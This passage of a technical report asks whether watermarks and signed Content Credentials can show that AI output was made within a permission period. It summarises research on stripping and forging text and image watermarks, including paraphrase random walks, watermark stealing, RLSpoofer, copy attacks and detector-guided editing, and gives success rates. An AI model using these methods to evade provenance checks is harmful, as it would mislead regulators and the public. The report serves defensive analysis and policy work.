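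The company's permission would need 181 links, one for each day from 1 January to 30 June 2027. The regulator could send the company one link a day, and the company would use it as that day's watermark key. Unlike Micali's links, these would have to stay secret to prevent forgery. The chain would be used up by 1 July. If the regulator withdrew the permission in March, it would stop sending links then. Extending the permission to September would require a new chain, unless the regulator had made the first one longer than necessary.

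The reversed chain lacks the protection against backdating that TimeMark's chain provides. From the key for 30 June, the company can compute every earlier key back to 1 January, even if it deleted them all. It could then date a text to any day of the permission period, which would make the scheme useless for copyright disputes.

Issuing each key separately avoids both problems. The regulator either draws a new random key for each window or computes one from a master key and the date with a pseudorandom function. It gives the company only the current key, so someone who steals that key learns nothing about earlier or later ones. Storing a year of daily 32-byte keys takes less than 12 kilobytes.

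| Keys | What someone with today's key can compute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain as in TimeMark, *K*ₜ = *H*(*K*ₜ₋₁) | All later keys | One leaked key outlasts the expiry |
| Reversed chain, *K*ₜ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ₜ) | All earlier keys | The operator can backdate to any day of the permission |
| Separately issued keys | No other key | The regulator must deliver every key on time and guard the master key |

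Separately issued keys are the best of these options for an expiry, but they make an honest operator depend on the regulator to deliver a new key every day. If a delivery fails, the operator has to stop, leave its texts unmarked or use an old key, and an inspector might take any of these for a violation.

### Using June's key in July

None of these arrangements takes away a key that the operator already has. On 10 July the company can still mark its texts with the key for 30 June. A verifier who finds the June key will then wrongly conclude that the company generated the text while it was authorised. The detector identifies the key correctly but cannot tell when the company used it. This may be called the frozen-key problem.

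The TimeMark paper relies on supervision to control old keys. The keys are supposed to stay in the hardware module, and audits enforce a rule that the provider may not store them on its own systems. Such a rule suggests that the provider's software can read the current key at some point. A 32-byte key is 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper, so an audit of the provider's servers could easily miss a copy.

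A stricter design would keep the key inside the module, so the company could not copy it. The module would compute the seeds and switch to the next key by its own clock, which the company must not be able to change. But each seed depends on the text so far, so the software would have to call the module once for every token, or 945 times for the shortest text in the TimeMark test. Even then, the company could run the model without the module and publish unmarked text.

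The frozen key does not help the company against an inspector who questions the system directly. If the inspector asks on 10 July for a long answer about an event from that morning, the answer cannot date from June, whatever key it carries. If the regulator issues keys separately and stopped on 30 June, the company can reply only with an old key or with no watermark, and the inspector can treat either as evidence against it. The company's only other option is to get an answer from somebody else's authorised system.

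Texts found later are the difficult case. Sometimes the content reveals the breach, as when a text marked with a June key mentions something that happened in July. A verifier may also catch a careless operator if the keys keep changing after the expiry, as they do in TimeMark, where the chain advances with the clock and needs no one's permission. A company that forgot to renew would then mark its July texts with July keys, which would be strong evidence against it because it has no motive to fake such a date. A June date is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a company in breach would want the verifier to find one.

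TESLA faces a similar difficulty, because its old keys become public and anyone can use them to forge a message. Its receivers therefore note when each message arrives and reject it if the sender could already have disclosed the key by then. A watermark checker could likewise accept a June key only on a text that an outside party had recorded by the end of June, for example through a trusted timestamp or a platform's log of when a user posted it. This would rule out texts made later with a frozen key, but the date would then come from the record, and the watermark would show only whose system produced the text. The rule would also hurt honest users. If the company's model wrote a report in May and a customer first published it in August, the report would have no such record, so the checker would reject it.

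## Can a watermark be stripped from AI output?

A verifier can date a text from its watermark only while enough of the watermark remains. Anyone who has the text can weaken the watermark by shortening, editing or translating the text, or by asking another model to rewrite it. The operator can switch the watermark off, but everyone else has to change the words. The difficulty depends on how many words they must change and how much the changes worsen the text.

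### Editing some of the words

In the earlier example, 260 of 400 tokens are green and *z* is 6. Suppose an editor who doesn't have the key replaces half the tokens. About 130 of the 200 remaining tokens are green, and about 100 of the 200 new ones are green by chance. That makes 230 green tokens, and *z* falls to 30/10 = 3, below the threshold of 4.

This calculation assumes that the unchanged tokens keep their colours. But each token's colour depends on the tokens just before it, usually three to five according to *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025). Changing one word therefore also alters the seeds for the next few positions, and the unchanged tokens there are then green only about half the time.

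How much editing weakens the watermark depends on where the edits are. If an editor rewrites only the second half of the text, the score *z* falls from 6 to about 3. If the edits are scattered, a token still counts as evidence only if it and all the tokens that determine its seed survive. If each seed depends on the *h* preceding tokens and the editor replaces a share *r* of the tokens at random, *z* in this example is about 6(1 − *r*)^(*h*+1).

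| Preceding tokens that determine the seed | *z* after random replacement of half the tokens | Share of random replacements that brings *z* down to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed green list) | 3.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8% |

With a four-token seed, about 31 scattered replacements in 400 tokens are enough to strip the watermark. A fixed green list makes the watermark harder to remove by editing, but outsiders can learn the list more easily from samples. Watermarks are also harder to remove from longer texts. A text of 1,600 tokens with the same share of green tokens starts at *z* = 12, and an editor would have to replace about 20 per cent of it.

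A person can also hide a watermark without changing any of the marked words. If someone pastes the 400 tokens into a report with 1,600 tokens of human writing, the whole report has about 1,060 green tokens, compared with the 1,000 expected by chance, and *z* is only 2.7. The detector could check the report passage by passage, but each check adds another chance of a false match.

### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

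Better designs can make a watermark survive more edits, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible, given two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without badly damaging the content. The proof does not cover weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

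The first assumption is that the attacker can reliably tell whether a new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and the attacker could use the watermarked model itself to do the checking.

The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. The attacker can discard the changes that fail, but a long series of successful ones must be able to lead from any good answer to any other in a practical number of steps.

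In the proof, an attacker makes one small change after another and keeps only the versions that the judge accepts. This is a random walk through the set of all good answers to the prompt. After enough steps, the text hardly depends on the answer the attacker started with. It is then almost independent of the secret key, like a text by somebody who had never seen the watermarked answer. A detector flags such texts only at its false positive rate, ε, so the attacker removes the watermark with a probability close to 1 − ε. The designer could prevent this only by making the detector flag a large share of all good answers, including those that people write.

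The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works, and can use a much weaker model than the one that wrote the text. Some prompts, such as a set of equations with a prescribed format for the solution, have only one good answer. The attacker can't change that answer without making it worse, but the provider can't vary it to embed a watermark either.

Zhang and colleagues also expect attackers to benefit as models improve. They imagine a user who asks for an essay and adds an arbitrary numerical condition so strict that only one good essay meets it. A model that could comply would have no freedom to vary its words, so it could not embed a watermark. They present this only as a thought experiment, because the models of 2023 could not have met such a condition.

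The theorem does not apply to weak watermarks, and it guarantees only that removing the watermark preserves the text's quality, not its meaning. That may be enough for a student who needs any good essay on a topic, but not for someone who wants to pass on a particular news report or contract. The theorem also gives no usable estimate of the number of steps needed, which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *g*). Here *g* is the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix, and the set of possible texts is far too large for anyone to compute it.

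Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores favour the original. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a small loss of quality, but they include only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

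### Testing the two assumptions

Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote the most direct reply. They used Llama 3.1 70B and three watermarks to generate 270 watermarked texts, then attacked them with seven kinds of edit, from changing single words to changing whole documents.

To test whether the walks lose all trace of their starting points, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked language models which of two original texts an edited version came from. In 4,555 tests, some after as many as 1,000 edits, the models always identified the right original, although a few hard cases needed a stronger model. The walks had therefore not gone nearly as far as the proof requires. The researchers also doubt that small edits can connect all good answers. Someone who turned *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject.

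This is a good objection to the proof but a weaker one to the attack, because edits can remove a story's watermark long before they destroy its plot. In one combination of watermark and edit, the attack removed the watermark from 75 per cent of the texts, though the models could still trace every text to its original.

The assumption that the judge is reliable also held up poorly. People compared 795 edited texts with the originals, and the researchers checked automatic judges against those ratings. The best judge scored 77.4 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and missed ones. An attacker consults the judge at every step, so these errors accumulate.

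The attacks removed the watermark from 26.1 per cent of the texts. Ten volunteers then reviewed a sample of these successes, and Harel-Canada and colleagues put the success rate at 10.5 per cent after excluding texts that had become worse than the original. But that average includes kinds of edit that almost never work, which a sensible attacker would avoid. With the best edit for each watermark, the rates were 18, 23 and 49 per cent, each based on at most 20 reviewed texts. Attackers willing to accept a slightly worse text would succeed more often. Some attacks were also slow. A single step of one whole-document method took 213 seconds, so a hundred steps would take almost six hours for one text.

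### Removal rates and usable text

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, reported much higher figures with simpler attacks. The researchers ran five general attacks against six text watermarks, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of 100 prompts, which gave 26,096 attacked texts. They set a target false positive rate of 1 per cent for each detector. A separate language model rated the quality of the results, and a score of 3 counted as acceptable.

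The table averages their results for prompts from a collection of web text.

| How the attack changes the text | Information needed besides the text | Watermark removed | Removed, with acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the passages most likely to carry the watermark | None | 90% | 51% |
| Rewrites everything with a general language model | None | 87% | 69% |
| Replaces individual tokens | The prompt and the watermarked model's token probabilities | 85% | 29% |
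| Paraphrases with a specialised model | None | 82% | 59% |
| Searches through many small edits | The prompt | 79% | 36% |

Li and colleagues warn that removal rates alone can overstate how strong an attack is in practice. In their SynthID-Text results for two of the models, replacing individual tokens removed the watermark from 186 of the 191 texts that had a detectable one, but only 49 of the resulting texts were of acceptable quality. Rewriting the whole text removed the watermark slightly less often, from 178 of 192 texts, but was more useful because 170 of those were acceptable.

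The last two columns of the table have different denominators, so quality explains only part of the gap between them. The removal rate counts only texts whose watermark was detectable before the attack, while the final column counts all texts. This matters most for prompts that lead to weak watermarks. On a set of general instructions, the detector found SynthID-Text in only 113 of 200 texts before any attack. Rewriting removed it from 112 of them, and 104 of the results were acceptable, a success rate of 52 per cent of all 200 texts. The rate for the web-text prompts was 85 per cent, but the difference arose because fewer of the general-instruction texts had a detectable watermark to remove, not because the watermark was more robust.

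Zhang and colleagues' attack, which searches through many small edits, succeeded about half as often as a plain rewrite by a language model. The practical threat to text watermarks therefore does not depend on whether the theorem's assumptions hold. A person who has an equally good model without a watermark does not even need to rewrite the text, since that model can answer the original prompt.

The 69 per cent in the table and the 10.5 per cent from the volunteers measure different things, because the volunteers rejected any text that was worse than the original, whereas the automatic judge accepted anything above a fixed score. The attacks also differed, and the watermarked texts in the smaller study came from a much larger model. Li and colleagues had no independent human ratings, so their figures for acceptable quality may be too high. In both studies, though, attacks succeeded considerably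 less often when the text also had to be usable.

An attacker can also try to learn a watermark's rule before removing the watermark. Against the green-list watermark, the best of five such methods produced acceptable, unmarked text in 60 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the watermark's settings. The best general attack, which does not learn the rule, succeeded in 59 to 80 per cent. Another of the five methods took 40 to 46 hours to process 100 texts and succeeded in only 20 to 46 per cent of cases. Changing the key every day would make the rule harder to learn, but it would not protect against a plain rewrite, which requires no knowledge of the key.

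### Images

An editor can slightly change every pixel of a picture without visible effect, which has no equivalent in text. Developers therefore build image watermarks to survive common edits. Google's SynthID is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Google now lets users remove the visible watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*), so people will rely more on the invisible one.

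*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a watermark that encodes a secret string of bits cannot reliably survive independent changes to more than half of those bits. An attacker who flips each bit with a probability of one half produces a random string unrelated to the original, so a detector that still found a watermark in it would also find one in other random strings. For an alphabet of *q* symbols, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/*q*, or three quarters when there are four symbols. The researchers, three of whom worked on the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, also construct codes that tolerate any smaller share, so the limit is exact.

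An attacker may reach that limit easily. Francati and colleagues tested a recent watermark that hides such a code in the starting noise of a diffusion model. One edit, of a kind that any photo application offers, flipped about half of the hidden bits. The decoder consistently failed to recover the code, and the picture looked intact. The attack needed no access to the detector and almost no computing time. They tested only one scheme, though, and other image watermarks may well survive the same edit.

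Sometimes a provider can recover a watermark after an attack. *PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, 2026) tested four starting-noise watermarks against an attack that uses a public image model to calculate faint changes to an image. After the attack, the detector found one watermark in 10 to 25 per cent of images and two others in at most 1 per cent. One of those two was the scheme that Francati and colleagues had tested. To remove the attacker's changes, the defence repeatedly takes the image a short way back towards noise and then cleans it up, with more cleaning than noising each time. The detector then found all three watermarks in 97 to 100 per cent of the images.

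The developers tested their own defence, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way round it. The defence also requires the provider's image model, so an outside verifier would need the provider's help.

A dispute in April 2026 concerned SynthID's image watermark, which is in everyday use. According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, a software developer claimed to have decoded the watermark and published a tool. He admitted that he had not erased it and had only confused the detector enough that it gave no answer. A Google spokesperson denied that the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks. The two statements are compatible, and Punto Informatico concluded that the developer had partly analysed the system without really breaking it. A watermark that remains in the image but can't be detected doesn't help a verifier unless Google can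 improve the detector, as Duong and colleagues did for other watermarks.

Access to a detector helps attackers as well as verifiers, because attackers can test each change and stop once the watermark is gone. In text experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, attacks with a fixed number of steps removed the watermark in 26.1 per cent of cases, before any human review. The rate would have been 36.4 per cent if the attacker could have stopped at the step where the detector's score was lowest. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors, while Google released its SynthID detector for images and video worldwide on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*).

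### Losing the date before the watermark

The date a watermark carries is easier to lose than the watermark itself. When an editor rewrites half of the earlier 400-token text in one block, *z* falls to 3. With a single key to test, this is fair evidence of a watermark, since only about 1 in 740 unmarked texts would score as high. But if the provider changes keys daily and the verifier has to search a year of them, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one wrong key also scores 3 or more, leaving the verifier unable to tell which day is right.

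A date in the payload becomes harder to read in the same way. In the earlier calculation for 16 bits, the detector read the whole payload correctly in 37 per cent of unedited texts. If half of the tokens carrying each bit are replaced, this falls to about 2 per cent. Error correction would help, but only up to a limit.

After the strongest version of the attack, the detector still found the fourth image watermark that Duong and colleagues tested in every image, but it read only about half of the payload bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. A verifier would have known that the image came from the provider, but not when.

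A completely successful attack leaves no trace of the date. If a customer has an unmarked model rewrite one of the company's July answers, the detector cannot distinguish the result from a rewritten June answer, a text from a system that never had a watermark, or a text by a person. The verifier cannot conclude that the permission had expired, or even that there was ever a permission to check. An honest customer who heavily edits a report that the model wrote in May may also lose the ability to show that it dates from the authorised period.

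Rewriting can also replace one watermark with another. If the company had somebody else's authorised system fully rewrite its July answers, they would carry that system's watermark, with a current date if the watermark included dates. The new watermark would be genuine and would correctly show which system last wrote the words, but the verifier would find no sign of the system whose permission had run out.

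## Can a watermark be forged?

The company can hide its breach by stripping the watermark from its July answers, but to pass a checkpoint that requires a valid watermark, it has to forge one. A forger can learn the watermark's pattern from samples, alter a text that already has a genuine watermark, copy a watermark from one item to another, or misuse the secret key. The forger may be the operator whose permission has ended, or an outsider who wants to blame an authorised operator for something its system never generated.

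### Learning the pattern from samples

A green-list watermark makes certain words more common after certain other words. An attacker can estimate which words those are by comparing many marked texts with ordinary writing, without learning the key. The attacker then makes a different model favour the same words, and the detector may attribute that model's output to the victim. Jovanović and colleagues developed a practical version of this attack in 2024 and called it watermark stealing. Their method makes several guesses about which preceding words determine the green list and combines them into one fixed rule.

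In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the attack choose again among such guesses at every word. They tested both versions on three watermarks in two open models, OPT-2.7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had 10,000 marked texts but no key and no access to a detector, and used a different model to write 200-token forgeries. The table shows how many texts the detector accepted at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

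| Watermark | Genuine texts accepted | Forgeries accepted, 2024 method | Forgeries accepted, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 2–4% | 4–13% |
| Unbiased, which adjusts probabilities but preserves them on average | 97–100% | 5–9% | 18–20% |

Against the green list, the adaptive attack did as well with 2,000 marked texts as the 2024 method did with 10,000. But a stricter threshold, such as *z* = 4, would stop many of the forgeries. The green-list detector gave the adaptive forgeries an average score of about 2.7, compared with 8 to 9 for genuine texts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the forgeries also read worse than ordinary output.

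*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of samples needed to 100 pairs of texts, each consisting of an unmarked text and the watermarked model's paraphrase of it. The attack uses reinforcement learning on these pairs to train a small model to paraphrase other texts with the watermark's typical word choices while keeping their meaning. Training a 4-billion-parameter attacker model took about an hour and a half on four professional graphics cards. The attack needs no detector and no knowledge of how the watermark works.

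The researchers tried five attacker models against six watermarks, with 400 test texts for each watermark. They counted a forgery as successful if the detector accepted it and its meaning stayed close to the original's. Success rates ranged from 29.0 to 62.0 per cent. Many other forgeries passed the detector but strayed too far in meaning. For one variant of the green list, for example, the detector accepted 87.0 per cent of one attacker's forgeries, but only 56.5 per cent met both conditions.

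The highest success rate, 62.0 per cent, is fragile. It comes from one attacker model and a watermark called PF, which preserves the watermarked model's probabilities on average. When Huang and colleagues doubled the training set to 200 pairs, that attacker's success rate fell to about 25 per cent. The results for the original green list are steadier, at 52 to 58 per cent for all five attackers. In three of the 30 combinations, a simpler method that imitated 10,000 paraphrases did slightly better than RLSpoofer.

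These rates are not directly comparable with those for adaptive stealing, because RLSpoofer rewrote existing 500-token texts and a longer text gives the detector more evidence. Both studies targeted small open models, and nobody has published a similar test on a commercial service's watermark with its real key.

### Changing a few words in a marked text

A forger who knows nothing about the watermark can take a genuine marked text and change what it says. Inserting "not" into a safety instruction may be enough. This attack, usually called piggyback spoofing, requires one marked text and no computing.

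The earlier 400-token text with a four-token seed keeps its watermark even after about 30 scattered replacements. This tolerance is meant to make the watermark hard to strip, but it also lets a forger change names, figures and dates without removing the watermark.

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how a watermark's robustness to editing can harm the provider. A detector that still finds the watermark after 30 edits will find it whether those edits correct the spelling or make the text defamatory, because the detector measures only how well the words fit the key. A digital signature has the opposite weakness, since anyone can invalidate it by adding a comma to the text.

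A seed based on fewer preceding tokens makes a watermark harder to strip but easier to learn. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that learn a watermark from sample texts. Against a watermark based on Gumbel sampling, the attacks forged most texts when the seed depended on two preceding tokens and at most 3 per cent when it depended on three.

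DualGuard tries to make the watermark sensitive specifically to harmful edits. A neural network reads the text so far and produces two watermark patterns, which are nearly identical for harmless text and very different for malicious text. As the model writes, the software uses the first pattern if the text is harmless and the second if it is malicious. If a detector later finds that malicious text fits the second pattern, the model probably wrote it; otherwise, somebody probably altered a harmless original.

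Li and colleagues measured the results with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered text a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary green-list watermark scored 0.50 and DualGuard 0.93. On the harder task of telling whether an attacker or the model had produced the malicious content, DualGuard scored 0.87.

DualGuard's results at a usable threshold are weaker than these averages suggest. When the detector was allowed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of texts, it caught 26 to 78 per cent of the altered ones, depending on the model and type of text. It traced malicious content to an attacker in 38 to 52 per cent of cases. In the tests, a language model made the harmful changes, and a classifier kept only the texts it rated as malicious. Changing "June" to "July" does not make a text malicious by that standard, so DualGuard would probably miss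 a false date.

### Copying a mark between images

The watermark in a text consists of its choice of words, so nobody can transfer it to different words. Many image watermarks, however, add much the same pattern to every picture. In 2000, Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel described the copy attack, in which a forger estimates the hidden pattern in a marked picture and adds it to an unmarked one.

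Similar attacks work on newer watermarks that hide a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) ran three such attacks against seven existing watermarks and their own, ISTS, using 100 pairs of images. The table shows the share of forged images that the detector accepted at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

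| What the forger uses | Seven existing watermarks | ISTS |
|---|---|---|
| One marked image and a substitute diffusion model | 11–100%, with four at 95% or more | 0% |
| One marked image and an image encoder | 4–100% | 37% |
| The average difference between many marked and unmarked images | 0–3% for six, 100% for one | 0% |

The forger needs neither the provider's model nor its detector. For the first two attacks, one picture that somebody has posted online is enough.

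ISTS makes copying harder by using the picture's content to choose the pattern's position and the step at which it enters the image. A pattern copied from a picture of a dog would probably be in the wrong place for a picture of a parliament. The attackers in the tests did not know this rule. A forger who did might copy from a marked picture of a similar subject, for which the software would probably choose the same position.

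The second part of ISTS, two-sided detection, mainly helps against stripping. An attacker can strip such a watermark by pushing the hidden pattern towards its exact opposite, so the detector also checks for the opposite. This raised the AUC against the strongest removal attack from 0.71 to 0.82. It made almost no difference to forgery (AUC 0.64 without it and 0.63 with it, where lower is better), because a forger aims for the pattern itself.

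### Misuse of the key

Anyone with the secret key can put the watermark on any text, including text a human wrote. The result passes every check because the watermark is technically genuine, and comparing writing styles or scores cannot expose it. The key holder might be an employee of the provider, someone who stole the key, or a verifier who was given it to run the detector. TimeMark's chain of keys limits backdating by a provider that has deleted its old keys, but it does not prevent misuse of the current one.

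Shared keys also make disputes hard to settle. Suppose the regulator sends the company a new key each day and keeps a copy to check texts. If a text marked with that day's key turns up, either of them could have marked it. The company can accuse the regulator of fabricating evidence, and a court cannot tell from the watermark who is right. A digital signature would avoid this problem, because the regulator could check it without being able to create one.

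### Putting a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues have proposed watermarks that carry a digital signature in their payload. Anyone could check a text for the watermark, but only the holder of the private key could add it. Milis and colleagues point out that the detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original text, so light editing can make the watermark undetectable. They add that such a watermark is impractical to construct where the model has little choice of words.

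A signature is hard to embed in text because it is long. A common type has 512 bits, as many as 16 of WeaveMark's 32-bit messages. At the same density, it would take 3,200 tokens, or about 2,400 English words. If WeaveMark recovered each of the 16 pieces independently, and as often as it recovered those messages, the whole signature would be readable in only about 18 per cent of unedited texts without further error correction.

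### Who may run the detector?

As long as signatures do not fit, a public text detector has to rely on a secret key, and people can use its answers to guide an attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that free access would let attackers check and perfect their forgeries. Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much an attacker gains. They tried to make the detector accept human-written texts, either by rewriting the whole text or by replacing 10 per cent of the words. The table gives the better of the two results for each watermark, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

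| Watermark | No detector | Detector that answers yes or no | Detector that scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel sampling, one key | 0.2% | 0.6% | 56.3% |
| Gumbel sampling, two keys | 0.1% | 0.3% | 48.3% |
| Green list, one key | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, two keys | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

How much detail a detector reports matters much more than whether it is public. A detector that reports only a *p*-value is nearly as dangerous as one that scores every token, because an attacker can replace one word at a time and see how the *p*-value changes. Publishing the key would give attackers the score of every token.

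A yes-or-no detector helps more with stripping. For Gumbel sampling with one key, it raised the success rate of rewriting from 70.4 to 81.4 per cent, and the rewritten texts stayed slightly closer to the originals. The provider could slow this down by limiting queries.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. The software picks one of the keys at random for each token. The provider runs a public detector for one key and keeps the other private. A forger who follows the public detector raises only the public score. The two scores should be about equal in a genuine text, so a large gap suggests forgery. In a test, the provider's check wrongly flagged 0.17 per cent of 5,992 genuine texts as forged.

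A careful forger can keep the gap between the public detector's result and the provider's full check small by stopping soon after the public detector accepts the text. The best attack with access to detailed scores, allowed to change up to 20 per cent of the words, passed the public detector 99.9 per cent of the time and the provider's full check 44.7 per cent of the time. Milis and colleagues conclude that detection could be public because the added risk, though real, is limited.

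That conclusion is reasonable for a detector that answers only yes or no. It is less convincing for one that gives scores, because the public would accept almost every forgery and only the provider could find out that some were false. The public would still depend on the provider in any dispute, and a provider accused of generating something harmful has an interest in the outcome. Restricting the detector offers less protection for images, because a forger may need only one marked picture.

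A public detector that also reported a date would need a much stricter threshold, because it would have to try many keys. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per key, about 31 per cent of unmarked texts would match at least one of a year's daily keys. A forger who would accept any date would therefore need only about three attempts.

### Forged dates and replayed text

None of these experiments involved forging a date or using keys that changed over time, so applying their results to expiring permissions is an extrapolation. Any conclusion about them depends heavily on who shares a key.

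If all authorised operators use the same key on a given day, the company can send a competitor's system 100 texts to paraphrase on 10 July, train a small model on the results and start forging that day's watermark within hours. Changing the key daily would not prevent this. If each operator has its own keys and the regulator stopped supplying the company's on 30 June, no text carries a July key for the company, so it has nothing to learn from or copy. It could still imitate the competitor's watermark. An inspector who queries the company's system would notice the wrong key, but someone who finds the text online would attribute it to the competitor.

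A watermark that carries a permission number or an expiry date under one unchanging key is more vulnerable to forgery. An attacker would have six months to collect samples, and after the permission ended could still use what they had learned.

Forgery can also frame an honest operator. Suppose the company stops on time, but a rival takes a report that the company's model wrote in June and adds a sentence about an event in July. The watermark still identifies the company and gives a June date, so the new sentence makes it look as if the company kept running the model and marked its output with an old key. A verifier who relied on such inconsistencies to catch frozen keys would wrongly accuse the company. A company that did break the deadline could also claim that a rival had altered its text. A single text found online therefore justifies an inspection but does not prove a breach.

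If the company instead replays a stored June text to an inspector, neither DualGuard nor the two-key check would detect anything, since nobody has altered the text. Its date is correct but doesn't show whether the system is authorised now. The company could also change a few names in the stored text to fit the inspector's question, and the watermark would survive. However, turning the stored text into a long answer about that morning's news would take far more than 30 edits.

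## Do signed credentials on files handle expiry better?

A digital signature is too long to hide in the word choices of an ordinary text, but a file can carry one alongside its content, together with exact dates. Content Credentials is the main standard for signed credentials on media files. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit within the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists 2.4 as the current version and reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance tests by May 2026. The standard covers images, video, audio and documents, and version 2.3 added plain text files.

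### How a Content Credential works

Suppose the company's model generates a picture. Under version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January, the software can build a credential in six steps:

1. It records statements about the picture, for example that an AI model generated it, and with which tool. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the assertions. This hash, the hard binding, ties the credential to one particular file.
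3. It lists the assertions in a document called a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim with the company's private key.
4. It attaches the company's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the matching public key and between which dates the certificate is valid. If that authority has its own certificate from a higher one, the software attaches that too. The result is a chain of certificates.
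5. It can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the result.
6. It embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the file.

To check the file, the verifier's software recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the public key. It then follows the chain of certificates up to an authority on its trust list. C2PA maintains one such list for signers and another for time-stamping authorities. If the signature is intact but the chain doesn't lead to an authority on the list, the credential counts as "valid" but not "trusted". Changing a single pixel breaks the match with the hash, so a forger can't alter a few details and keep the credential, whereas a watermark can survive such edits.

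### Four cases of expiry

The company can't sign new files after its certificate expires, but the expiry date doesn't limit how long the files it has already signed remain acceptable. Sony sells the ability to sign on similar terms. Photographers in the US pay $24.99 a year for the licence that lets certain cameras embed credentials, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

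Suppose the regulator acted as a certificate authority and gave the company a certificate valid from 1 January to 30 June 2027. This would be a new use for such certificates, which identify a signer and don't grant permission to run a model. The table shows how software that follows version 2.3 should treat the company's files if somebody checks them in August.

| When the company signed | Trusted timestamp | Result in August |
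|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 15 May | Accept |
| 15 May | None | Reject |
| 10 July | 10 July, or none | Reject |
| 15 February, before the regulator revoked the certificate on 10 March | 15 February | Accept, if the file contains proof that the certificate was good at the time |

The first file passes because the software compares the certificate's dates with the timestamp rather than today's date. Without a timestamp, the software has to use today's date, so the second file passes on 29 June and fails on 1 July although nobody has changed it. A missing timestamp would explain the Arizona image whose credential passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. The company can add a timestamp after signing, but only until 30 June. Some camera makers now add timestamps for their customers. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps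 to pictures from two of its cameras.

In the third case, the company can still sign files with its private key in July. It could also set its clock back and write a June date into the file. Version 2.3 lets signers state their own time of signing, but the software does not use that time to decide whether the certificate was valid. To pass, the July file would need a June timestamp, which only the time-stamping authority can make. Requiring that timestamp solves the frozen-key problem that watermarks have.

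The time-stamping authority has to be trustworthy, though. Version 2.3 doesn't require the verifier's software to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked, and it accepts old timestamps after the certificate has expired. Someone who stole the authority's key could therefore backdate signatures. C2PA could remove the authority from its trust list, but the authority's genuine timestamps would then fail too.

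The company could also get round the deadline more simply, by signing its July files under an ordinary certificate from another authority on the trust list. The credential would be genuine and "trusted", but it would contain nothing about the regulator's permission. To catch this, a verifier would have to require the regulator's certificate specifically. Even then, the company could show an inspector in July a picture from May, and its credential would correctly pass.

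### Signed before a revocation

The fourth case is harder because software needs evidence of a certificate's status at a past moment. When the company signs, its software should request a signed reply from the certificate's issuer confirming that the certificate is still good, and attach it to the file. If the timestamp falls within the period the reply covers, a verifier may accept the file without going online, even after the regulator revokes the certificate in March. C2PA's *Security Considerations* presents it as a benefit that people can validate a credential indefinitely, whatever later happens to the certificate.

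The reply stays usable for a while after the issuer sends it. If it has no end date, version 2.3 lets it cover signatures for 24 hours. If the regulator revokes the certificate at noon on 10 March, the company could still attach a reply from that morning to files it signs in the afternoon, and a verifier who relies on the attached reply would accept them.

If the file contains no usable reply, the verifier's software may ask the issuer directly. A file timestamped before the revocation is meant to still pass. But version 2.3 also requires the timestamp to fall within the period the new reply covers, and a reply from August does not cover February. Taken literally, this rule would reject the February file even if nobody had revoked the certificate, so it is probably a drafting error.

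The online check is optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is verifying. If the software skips the check or gets no answer, it records that and can still treat the credential as valid. Anyone who can block the verifier's connection can therefore hide a revocation.

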